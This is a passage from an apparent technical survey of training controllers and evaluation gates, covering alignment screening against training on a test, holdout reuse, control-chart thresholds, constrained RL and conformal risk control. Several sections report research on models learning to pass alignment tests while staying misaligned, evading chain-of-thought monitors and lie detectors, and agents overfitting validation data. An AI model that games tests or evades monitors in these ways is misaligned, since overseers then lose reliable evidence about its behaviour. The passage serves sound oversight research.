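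The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. Reward models are useful because this assumption is false. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. The paper argues that the minimum would still be enormous, but its argument assumes that outcomes within a group are equally attainable.

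In the paper's more hopeful theorem, Goldilocks' law, the constraint on the agent is a KL penalty, as in RLHF. The theorem proves only that some combination of proxy and penalty weight improves on present performance. It doesn't show how to find either. The paper acknowledges that limiting an AI system's capability limits the value it can produce, and suggests continuously learning human preferences as a possible alternative.

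Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much fresh feedback could help. Suppose developers divide a reinforcement-learning run into k equal stages and train a new reward model at the start of each. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in the stages add up to d, the total gain is d(α − β log d + β log k). The gain then peaks at k times the original distance from the starting model, and the peak is k times as high. They expect this to fail when the stages become very short, and they did not test it.

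## Screening with a signal compared with training on it

If training raises a signal, the controller can only try to stop training in time. Developers can keep some signals out of training altogether. For example, they might finish a model, run an alignment test on it and discard the model if it fails. Researchers disagree about how much safer this is than training on the test.

### Discarding models that fail

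The forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer) summarises an argument by Matt MacDermott that the two uses are very different. Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of the ideas work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If they try 1,000 ideas at random, they can expect these results:

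| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned, so developers who keep trying ideas until a model passes have a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. Since 18% of models pass, it takes 5.6 attempts on average to get one that passes.

Suppose the developers instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, and that a small change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough for it to pass. Training will probably find such a change for nearly every misaligned model. Passing is then no longer evidence of alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%. This figure is less certain than the 50%, which is simple arithmetic, because it depends on which changes training finds first.

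Screening can't make up for a weak test and poor ideas. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A second test helps a great deal if the two tests make independent mistakes. With two tests of the original quality, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 1,000 pass both, so a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. The average number of attempts doubles to 11.

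The 50% figure assumes that each idea has its own independent chance of working and that developers don't use rejections to decide what to try next.

Alignment ideas probably don't succeed or fail independently, because those that come from the same researchers and rest on the same theory tend to fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with 20% of the ideas working, or hard, with none working. On average, 10% still work. But if alignment is hard, developers who keep trying will eventually get a model that passes, and it will certainly be misaligned. If alignment is easy, 69% of passing models are aligned. Since the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance that the developers' passing model is aligned is half of that, about 35%.

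The number of rejections is then evidence too. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, it has only a 19% chance, because so many failures suggest that alignment is hard. A screening controller should therefore record its rejections and set a limit on them, after which a single pass is not enough.

### When training on the signal gives better odds

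The argument for training on the test starts from the same arithmetic, written in odds (the probability that a model is aligned divided by the probability that it is not):

odds after a pass = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds before the test.

The fraction in brackets is the test's likelihood ratio. In MacDermott's example it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, because more misaligned models pass. But it may also make more models aligned in the first place, and the result depends on the product of the two. Here is one invented case for each side:

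| | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Training on the test helps a lot | 60% | 100% | 80% | 65% |
| Training on the test helps a little | 20% | 100% | 90% | 22% |

If training helps a lot, a model that passes the test is more likely to be aligned than under screening, even though the test is nearly useless after training, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25. If training only doubles the share of aligned models, the gain does not make up for the weaker test. With a likelihood ratio of 1.25, training has to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 44% to match screening. An increase that large is most plausible if the signal acts early in training, before the model is capable enough to fool the test.

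A small budget also favours training on the signal. Suppose developers can do only two runs and will use the second model even if it fails the screen. Screening then gives a 17% chance of an aligned model, while training on the signal gives 22% in the case where it helps only a little. If they would rather use no model than one that failed, screening is still better, because a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

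Experiments give some support to both sides. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reviews experiments and reports that, in some of them, penalising models for what a monitor flagged reduced the flags more than the behaviour. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a less direct use of a monitor in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. To label training data, they sent responses that a lie detector flagged as suspicious to a trusted reviewer and the rest to a cheaper, more fallible one. They then used the labels for RLHF.

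With a detector that caught 99% of the deceptive responses in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. If the detector had still caught 99% of deceptive responses, at most 1% of all responses would have been both deceptive and undetected, so it missed a far larger share of deceptive responses after training than before, even though it had affected training only through the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues find the lower rate in the larger model encouraging, since it suggests that the method works better as models grow. Whether the training was worth the loss in detection depends on how much deception the same procedure produces without a detector.

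Detectors also worked less well on unfamiliar data. When set to catch 90% of deceptive responses, detectors trained on the same kind of data flagged at most 1.9% of honest responses, while detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 67%.

Developers with several signals can train on some and reserve the others for screening, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends. With two independent tests of MacDermott's quality, screening on both gives a 90% chance of alignment and takes an average of 11 attempts. Training on one and screening on the other gives a 94% chance with an average of 1.7 attempts if training helps a lot, or a 71% chance with an average of 4 attempts if it helps a little. These figures assume that training on one test doesn't damage the other, which is less likely the more the two tests have in common.

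### How a gate becomes a target

MacDermott's other premise, that rejections do not influence later proposals, rarely holds for an automated controller. A controller that rejects a model may adjust it and test it again instead of starting afresh. Suppose each such repair is a small change that lets the model pass without affecting whether it is aligned. If the controller repairs a share s of the rejected models and discards the rest, the chance that the model it finally accepts is aligned is

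(0.09 + 0.01s) / (0.18 + 0.82s).

| Share of rejected models repaired | Chance that the accepted model is aligned |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 10% |

Repairing every rejected model gives the same 10% as training on the test, even though the test score was never part of a gradient. Some repairs fix the underlying problem, but a controller that repairs every rejected model would have to align about half of the misaligned models it rejects to match one that starts over after each rejection.

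A gate also becomes a training target if the outputs it accepts are used as training data. Suppose a model gives good answers 10% of the time, and a test with MacDermott's error rates always gives the same result for the same answer. Half of the accepted answers are then good. A model that learns to imitate them exactly gives good answers half the time, and all its answers pass. One round of training has achieved as much as screening would, but the test can no longer separate the model's good answers from its bad ones.

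*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested this procedure on models that already had a particular flaw. The models wrote several answers to each prompt, a separate reward model selected among them, and the models then trained on the selected answers. Among models that exploited flaws in their rewards, misalignment fell in 13 of 20 runs, which could easily be chance. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, systematically increased. The paper concludes that developers should treat this kind of filtering as a change to the model's alignment and audit it.

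A learner with access to the test data can also affect the gate directly. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI research agents the individual validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the model's validation result was more than 10% better than its result on data the agents had never seen.

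Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect this. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the model's design of at most 128 tokens, and asked it to rebuild the model. If the original result depended on details of the validation data, the description was too short to convey them. The rebuilt model did clearly worse on validation than the original at all 38 of these checkpoints, and at only 6 of the other 64.

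Sometimes a signal enters training by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the signal used to oversee their training. One went unnoticed for a long time. Developers therefore have to verify Or's externality condition in the software, for example by logging every process that reads the signal.

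### Repeated use of the same held-out data

Even if the learner never has access to the test data, each test result reveals a little about them. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how much this can inflate a test score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest in a vote. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set.

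Blum and Hardt (2015) proved in *The Ladder* that when an analyst receives exact scores for k models on n held-out examples, the error in estimated accuracy can grow in proportion to √(k/n). In their proof, the analyst submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 examples, the vote appears to be about 61% accurate. A controller can do much the same unintentionally by combining many settings that each scored slightly better on one probe set.

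Dwork and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy. The algorithm computes its average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training average, which the analyst already knew.
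3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus noise and reduces a budget B by one.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until B queries have overfitted. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as B grows more slowly than the square of that size.

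For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about 17 million held-out examples. If the analyst fixed all 1,000 queries in advance, about 530 would be enough. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for direct use. In their simulation, a version with looser settings prevented the overfitting with 10,000 examples.

A gate needs only yes-or-no answers. Dwork and colleagues describe a simpler method for such answers, SparseValidate, which limits both the number of checks and the number of failures. Suppose it allows 100 checks and at most three failures. About 160,000 sequences of verdicts are then possible before the last check. Each sequence leads the controller to one candidate, so only about 160,000 candidates could reach that check. The chance of misjudging the candidate that reaches it is at most about 160,000 times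 the chance of misjudging one chosen in advance.

That factor is less serious than it looks, because the chance of a misleading reading falls exponentially as the held-out set grows. To keep the chance of error at the last check below 5%, the gate needs about five times as many examples as for a single check. Gates that rarely reject anything, like Or's in normal training, therefore reveal little about their data.

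Blum and Hardt's Ladder suits a controller that keeps only the best model so far. For each new model:

1. Measure its loss on the held-out set.
2. If this is lower than the best reported loss by more than a step η, report the new loss, rounded to a multiple of η, as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

With a suitable η, the reported value is within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true loss among the k models so far, with high probability. With 10,000 held-out examples, going from 100 models to 10,000 increases this bound by about 10%, whereas √(k/n) grows tenfold. The Ladder avoids Thresholdout's heavier requirements because it estimates only the best model's loss, not every model's.

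The restriction seems to do little harm in practice. Blum and Hardt took 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition and ranked them using a version that sets η automatically. The ranking was almost the same as the one produced by the exact scores.

Several controllers that share a held-out set can weaken the guarantee. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Ten controllers that keep separate records but pool their results would need roughly ten times as much data. Sharing a single record of the best model avoids this increase.

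Bertran and colleagues used a stricter ladder, in which the agent learns only whether each model beat the best so far. With 50 models, at most seven improvements and 5,000 held-out examples, their bound on the error in measured accuracy is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. On all eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well as agents that received exact scores.

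The agents that received exact scores did not noticeably overfit either, even over several hundred attempts on some tasks. Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of good training strategies. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, a fresh agent given a description of at most 32 tokens came within 5% of the original validation result or beat it. Ordinary reuse of held-out examples may therefore do much less harm than the worst case, at least when there are thousands of examples and the agents are not trying to exploit them.

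Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extend the counting argument to systems that repeatedly replace themselves with improved versions. Their method, REUSE, also returns only decisions. Suppose p replacements have occurred before round t, and each round offers K candidates. Each comparison in that round may then have an error probability of at most

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p + 1)],

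where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p earlier rounds with replacements. With probability at least 1 − α, every replacement in the whole run is a real improvement.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a language model that proposed changes to a program for classifying types of forest. The table covers 30 runs of 200 rounds each, with 2,000 held-out examples:

| Rule for accepting a change | Real gain in accuracy (points) | Replacements per run | False improvements in all runs |
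|---|---|---|---|
| Largest measured gain | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Each change tested at the 5% level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% divided equally among all possible comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

Accepting the largest measured gain led to a false improvement about one time in five, but the final programs were as good as those from REUSE. Strict control matters more when every accepted change has to be sound than when only the final result counts. REUSE's large lead over equal division is puzzling because, with eight candidates per round, its formula is stricter than equal division for every replacement after the first. The error budget alone therefore cannot explain the difference.

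These methods limit overfitting to a held-out set, but they do nothing about the gap between the signal M and true health H.

### Controllers tuned from their own logs

A controller has its own settings, such as its threshold and how quickly its reference moves. Designers often choose these settings by comparing the results of past runs, and a program can do the same. The logs of those runs then serve as a held-out set that the controller uses repeatedly.

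Luck alone can make a setting look good. Suppose designers try 100 equally good settings in 20 runs each, and final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest average score will overstate that setting's true performance by about 2.2 points. Bertran and colleagues cite a large reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, which found that this kind of overfitting is common and usually mild but sometimes leads to a worse choice than the default settings.

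Designers could also use a ladder here, testing each new setting on a reserved group of runs and telling the tuning program only whether the setting beat the best so far. But each run counts as one example, and runs are expensive. With 20 runs instead of 5,000 examples, Bertran and colleagues' bound at the first improvement widens from 2.4 points to about 38. Thousands of short runs on small models would give a useful bound, but only for small models.

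The old controller also determines which outcomes the logs contain. If it stopped every run in which M fell below 70, the accepted runs that went wrong can show that this threshold was too low, but finding out whether it was too high requires outcomes from the runs it stopped. Letting a small random share of those runs continue, without deploying the resulting models, would provide those outcomes.

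Tuning can also hide failures from later tuning. Suppose a controller checks less often at stages of training where its logs show few failures. It will then find even fewer failures there, which will seem to justify checking less often still. A separate set of checks, run at a fixed rate and hidden from every tuning process, would show whether failures had really become rarer.

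## Setting the threshold and counting the cost

A threshold τ causes a false alarm when noise pushes a healthy model's reading below it, and misses a failure when an unhealthy model's reading is above it. Raising τ reduces missed failures but increases false alarms, so the right value depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### False alarms and missed failures

Suppose a healthy model's readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and τ is 3σ below their mean. A healthy reading then falls below τ on average 135 times in 100,000 checks. The table compares this limit with others, assuming noise is independent between checks. The last two columns give the average number of checks before an alarm when a failure lowers the mean by 2σ or 5σ.

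| Alarm rule | False alarms per 100,000 checks | Checks to notice a 2σ drop | Checks to notice a 5σ drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading below 2σ | 2,275 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| One reading below 3σ | 135 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| One reading below 4σ | 3 | 44 | 1.2 |
| Two in a row below 2σ | 51 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Two in a row below 3σ | 0.2 | 46 | 2.1 |

Requiring two consecutive readings below the 2σ limit causes fewer false alarms than acting on one reading below the 3σ limit, and it detects the smaller failure slightly sooner. However, it delays the response to a severe failure by one check. A controller can combine the rules by waiting for a second reading after a moderate breach and acting immediately on an extreme one. Requiring a second reading helps much less if noise persists between checks, because both readings then tend to have the same error.

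When failures are rare, most alarms are false. If 10 real failures occur in 100,000 checks and the 3σ limit catches them all, the controller gets 145 alarms, and only 7% of them are real.

The three-standard-deviation limit comes from factory quality control. According to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (statistical process control), Walter Shewhart, who introduced the control chart in 1924, considered it a reasonable balance between false alarms and missed problems. *What are Control Charts?*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, calls the usual false-alarm rate "purely arbitrary". Even a low rate becomes noticeable when checks are frequent. In an article for the standards organisation ASTM, Bzik calculates that measuring every four minutes, with three-standard-deviation limits on both sides, gives nearly one false alarm a day.

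The 0.135% figure also depends on the noise being normally distributed. In a NIST example with skewed data (counts averaging 0.8), a 3σ upper limit gives false alarms 0.9% of the time. Probe losses can be skewed in the same direction, since one badly handled example can raise the average greatly. A controller can instead set τ from its own record of healthy readings, though estimating such a small probability takes thousands of readings.

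A controller that changes a setting also needs a rule for changing it back. Suppose it lowers the learning rate when M falls below 70 and restores it when M rises above 70. If M averages 70 with a standard deviation of 1, the controller switches at about half of all checks. If it restores the rate only when M rises above 72, it switches at about 4% of checks. But the higher reset level delays recovery. When the average rises to 71, the controller takes about six checks to restore the learning rate instead of about one.

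### Correcting noise makes it worse

False alarms do more harm when the controller responds by adjusting the system. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming called such adjustments tampering and demonstrated their effect with a funnel. As the Deming Institute describes it, a marble drops through the funnel onto paper, and the aim is for it to stop as close as possible to a target.

Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* quotes Deming's four rules for the funnel experiment. The first leaves the funnel aimed at the target, so the marble misses by a random error e with variance σ². The second moves the funnel after each drop by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction. If the funnel is at f and the marble lands at f + e₁, both measured from the target, the funnel moves to f − (f + e₁) = −e₁, and the next marble lands at e₂ − e₁. The two errors are independent, so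 their variances add up to 2σ², and correcting by the full last error doubles the variance of a process that needed no correction.

The other two rules do worse. Reshef notes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that placing the funnel over the marble's last resting place moves the results further and further from the target. The variance under that rule grows by σ² with every drop.

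Smaller corrections add less variance. If the controller corrects a fraction g of each miss, the variance settles at 2σ²/(2 − g). With g = 0.1, the variance is 5% above σ², and the controller still removes 90% of a lasting offset within 22 drops. Small corrections therefore suit a system that drifts.

In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, Shraim (2018) had students launch a ball from a catapult. When they left the settings alone, the ball travelled 82.1 inches on average, and the range between the control limits was 11.1 inches. When they adjusted the catapult to hit 80 inches, the average moved slightly closer to the target, to 78.9 inches, but the range widened to 28.1. When they held the catapult steady and released the ball consistently, with no target, the range fell to 8.9. The range widened more under adjustment than the funnel calculation predicts, perhaps because the students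 overcorrected, though this was a small classroom demonstration.

Under Shewhart's method, one acts only on readings outside the control limits. Shraim calculates these limits as the mean plus or minus 2.66 times the average size of the change between consecutive readings. A controller could set the tolerance ε of a probe-loss gate in the same way. The limits would have to move with the expected reading, because a model's average loss should change as it learns.

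A slow decline can stay inside control limits for a long time, so NIST also treats a non-random pattern, such as a long run of readings on one side of the centre line, as a sign of trouble. In simulations reported by *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, two rules based on such runs detected 885 of 1,000 sustained shifts of two standard deviations and raised false alarms on 73 of 1,000 stable charts.

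### The multiplier as a price

A constraint also has a cost when it works perfectly, and the multiplier λ measures it. At the best solution under a binding constraint, the gradients satisfy ∇J = −λ∇M. Suppose the designer raises τ by a small amount Δ. M must then rise by Δ too, and any small change to the model that achieves this changes J by −λΔ. If V(τ) is the best task score available at threshold τ, then

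dV/dτ = −λ.

In the cosine problem, the lowest cos x under a limit of ε on sin x is √(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.6 this minimum is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.75, so loosening the limit to 0.61 should lower the minimum by about 0.0075. It actually falls by 0.0076, to 0.7924.

The multiplier λ accurately predicts the effect of moving the threshold only near its current value. For a move from 0.6 to 0.9, the predicted fall is 0.225, but the actual fall is 0.364. The prediction is also reliable only after λ has settled, since an oscillating multiplier has no single value to read. λ is measured in units of the loss that the learner minimises, so it does not directly give a change in accuracy.

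A designer can use λ to choose a safety margin. A binding constraint holds M at τ, so a final gate with the same τ would reject about half of the finished models because of noise. Training to a threshold 3σ higher reduces the rejection rate to 0.135% and lowers the task score by about 3σλ.

A sudden fall in λ can be a warning that the learner is gaming M. In the earlier example, a flaw gave the learner an easier way to raise its reading. λ, the loss in the objective for one more point of M, fell from 1 to 0.2, although the reading stayed exactly at the threshold. A genuine improvement in the learner could also lower λ, so a fall is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove gaming.

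### Measured costs in safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning offers the best measurements, because its benchmarks report reward and constraint violations separately. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced the Safety Gym tasks. The algorithms tested included PPO and a related method, TRPO, each with and without a multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep every update within the cost limit. According to OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, the methods with multipliers surprisingly outperformed CPO, overturning an earlier result.

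*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven constrained methods with ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Every run lasted 500 million steps, and most results are averages over ten random seeds. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table shows rewards at the easiest level, with costs in brackets.

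| Task | PPO, no constraint | PPO with a multiplier | Best constrained method within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.6 (100.4) | 34.3 (24.9) | Multiplier: 34.3 (24.9) |
| Point Push | 64.5 (227.7) | 26.6 (17.6) | FOCOPS: 64.3 (24.4) |
| Point Circle | 127.0 (45.0) | 89.9 (25.3) | CRPO: 114.5 (24.7) |
| Reacher Reach | 205.9 (84.8) | 100.2 (23.9) | PPOSauté: 176.6 (6.2) |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12.0) | Multiplier: 2,443 (12.0) |
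| Spider Lift | 16.8 (59.5) | 15.5 (9.6) | P3O: 16.6 (12.1) |
| Walker Pathway | 8,262 (15.0) | 8,974 (16.6) | P3O: 9,137 (16.2) |
| Humanoid Height | 5,230 (20.2) | 2,793 (6.4) | PPOSauté: 4,848 (17.3) |

The loss of reward depends heavily on the training method. In Point Push, a robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. Training with the multiplier lost 59% of the unconstrained reward, but FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy, lost less than 1% under the same budget. Most of the multiplier's loss therefore came from the training method rather than the constraint. In a separate test on Point Push with three seeds and 300 million steps, reducing PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the multiplier's reward from 25 to 81. This exceeded the unconstrained policy's reward, which suggests that the unconstrained policy was badly tuned too.

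On Humanoid Velocity, the best safe method lost 55% of the reward. The task rewards forward movement and limits speed, so the two aims conflict directly.

The fixed-penalty method subtracted costs from the reward with a weight of 1. It met the budget in 12 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, while the multiplier met it in 23 and exceeded it by 0.3 in the other. The fixed weight was too weak for Point Push, where the cost at the easiest level reached 151, six times the budget. The same weight was too strong for Humanoid Velocity, where the method used only 1.0 of the 25 allowed and got 9% less reward than the multiplier.

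Tomilin and colleagues also trained the multiplier with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it, so the same amount of tightening lost more reward when the budget was already strict. In the cosine problem it loses less reward as the limit becomes stricter, which is why no fixed weight could solve that problem. A suitable fixed weight may well exist for tasks like those Tomilin and colleagues used, though it would differ from task to task.

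Two policies can exceed a cost budget by the same average amount but differ in how often and how far they exceed it. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods, A-Lag and Safe AD, on a task with a four-legged robot. A-Lag exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes, by about 12 each time, and Safe AD exceeded it in 36%, by about 6 each time. Averaged over all episodes, the excess was about 2.2 for both. Which method is better depends on whether exceeding the budget by 12 is more than twice as bad as exceeding it by 6.

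Variation between runs also matters. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tests methods that learn from fixed datasets. On one button-pressing task, its own method had an average cost of 0.79 with a spread of 2.10, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of any single run.

Designers also have to convert a budget into a limit on the quantity that the algorithm controls. Tomilin and colleagues divide the budget by the episode length, so a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps gives a limit of 0.025 per step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the budget by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor that gives later steps less weight. With a typical γ of 0.99, the same budget gives a limit of 0.25 per step, which is ten times as high.

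### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same approach to language models. Developers train a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on separate human judgements of harmlessness. They then maximise helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that a multiplier adjusts the balance during training, and proposes replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty.

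A limit on the average cost lets many harmless answers offset a few very harmful ones. If 95 answers have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which meets a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

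A model may also meet the limit on the training sample by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and adds such a guarantee. None of these changes makes the cost model more accurate.

Helpfulness and safety may conflict in only a minority of cases. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) started from about 90,000 prompts, each with two answers, and kept the 3,552 (about 4%) where the answers differed in severity of harm and the more helpful one was not the safer one. In the rest, choosing the safer answer would not have meant giving up the more helpful one. This comparison covers only the two available answers, so it cannot show how much helpfulness a constraint would take away from a model that could write better ones.

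### Slower learning and discarded work

A constrained run can reach a good final score but take longer to get there. Tomilin and colleagues measured learning speed as the average reward over all of training, divided by the best final reward of any constrained method. P3O, which raises its penalty weight while the constraint is violated, scored 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the plain multiplier and 0.48 for its PID version. But P3O also exceeded the budget most on all but one of the tasks where any method exceeded it during training. These violations matter if training takes place on a real robot. The comparison leaves out unconstrained PPO, so it does not show how much the constraints slowed learning.

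False alarms waste computation in proportion to how much work each one discards. If a gate checks every step with a one-sided 3σ limit and a false alarm undoes only that step, 0.135% of training is wasted. If the system instead returns to the last checkpoint, and checkpoints are saved every 250 steps, each false alarm discards 125 steps on average and the waste rises to about 17%. A 4σ limit reduces that to about 0.4%. Systems that roll back many steps therefore need a looser limit or a rule that acts only after repeated breaches.

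Screening finished models uses more compute, because each rejection discards a whole run. In MacDermott's example, developers need 5.6 runs to get one model that passes. Taking the readings usually uses far less compute.

Some constraints do not reduce reward. On the easiest level of Walker Pathway, unconstrained PPO already stayed within the budget, and the multiplier version earned slightly more reward. On Humanoid Height, unconstrained PPO also met the budget and no method exceeded it during training, yet the multiplier version earned 47% less. This is unexpected, because a multiplier that starts at zero should stay there if nothing violates the constraint. One possible explanation is the per-step limit, which a short episode can exceed even when its total cost is below 25.

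A constraint can even improve the task score. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to design sequences in a simulation of protein engineering. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible, and the model learned little from testing them. Limits that allowed somewhat more than 60% of proposals to be infeasible gave slightly better final designs than having no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer tests.

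### A threshold with a guarantee

Control limits keep false alarms rare but do not limit missed failures. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, can do so. It needs n past cases in which an audit has established true health. Each case has a loss between 0 and B that can only fall as τ rises. For a tolerated risk a, the controller chooses the lowest τ that satisfies

(sum of the n losses at τ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ a.

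Suppose the loss is 1 if the gate accepts an unhealthy model and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. With 199 audited models and a tolerated risk of 5%, the sum plus 1 can be at most 10, so the controller sets τ to the lowest value at which the gate would have accepted no more than nine unhealthy models. The expected loss on the next model is then at most 5%. With fewer than 19 audited models, the extra 1 alone exceeds the limit, so the method provides no basis for accepting any model.

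The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. The next case is then no more likely to be bad than any audited case, so its expected loss equals the average over all n + 1. The next case's loss is unknown, so the rule replaces it with the worst possible value, B.

The 5% is the chance that the next model is both unhealthy and accepted. If the gate accepts only 10% of models, up to half of the accepted ones could be unhealthy. A designer may prefer to limit that share directly, but it can rise as τ rises, and the method requires a loss that never does. Prinster and colleagues extend the method to losses that can rise with τ. Their guarantee includes an extra term that grows with how sharply the loss changes with τ and how much one case can affect the choice of τ.

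Training can violate exchangeability. Models early in a run make different errors from later ones, so audits at step 1,000 may not represent the model at step 50,000. The controller also affects its own data, because the updates it accepts determine which models come next. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that this feedback makes the observations dependent and generally non-exchangeable, so the standard guarantee does not directly apply.

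A change of dataset can break the guarantee in practice. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) calibrated the method on one dataset and applied it to another. Both the standard method and an adaptive version exceeded the target risk in 14 of 16 transfers. A monitor that withheld any output it could not certify never exceeded the target, and it released 65% to 97% of outputs on the datasets where the target was achievable.

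Prinster and colleagues address one source of change, the learner's own policy. They start from a policy already known to be safe and limit how much more likely the new policy can make any action. If the safe policy chooses an action 10% of the time, the new policy would choose it 50% of the time, and the limit is a factor of 2, they cap the action's weight at 20% and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. They then reweight past observations by how likely the new policy is to repeat each action, and loosen the limit step by step while the estimated risk stays acceptable.

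This works because a policy's action probabilities are known. It does not cover a change in the situations where the policy is used, and in practice the researchers have to approximate the weights. It is also hard to apply to a gate on model updates, since nobody can calculate how likely training was to produce a particular set of parameters.

The monitor that withheld outputs makes no assumptions about how the data change, but it needs the true result even for the outputs it withholds. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* proves that no procedure can give the same guarantee under arbitrary change using results only from the outputs it releases. For a controller that stops training runs, the equivalent would be finding out how every stopped run would have ended, which would take as much compute as never stopping any.
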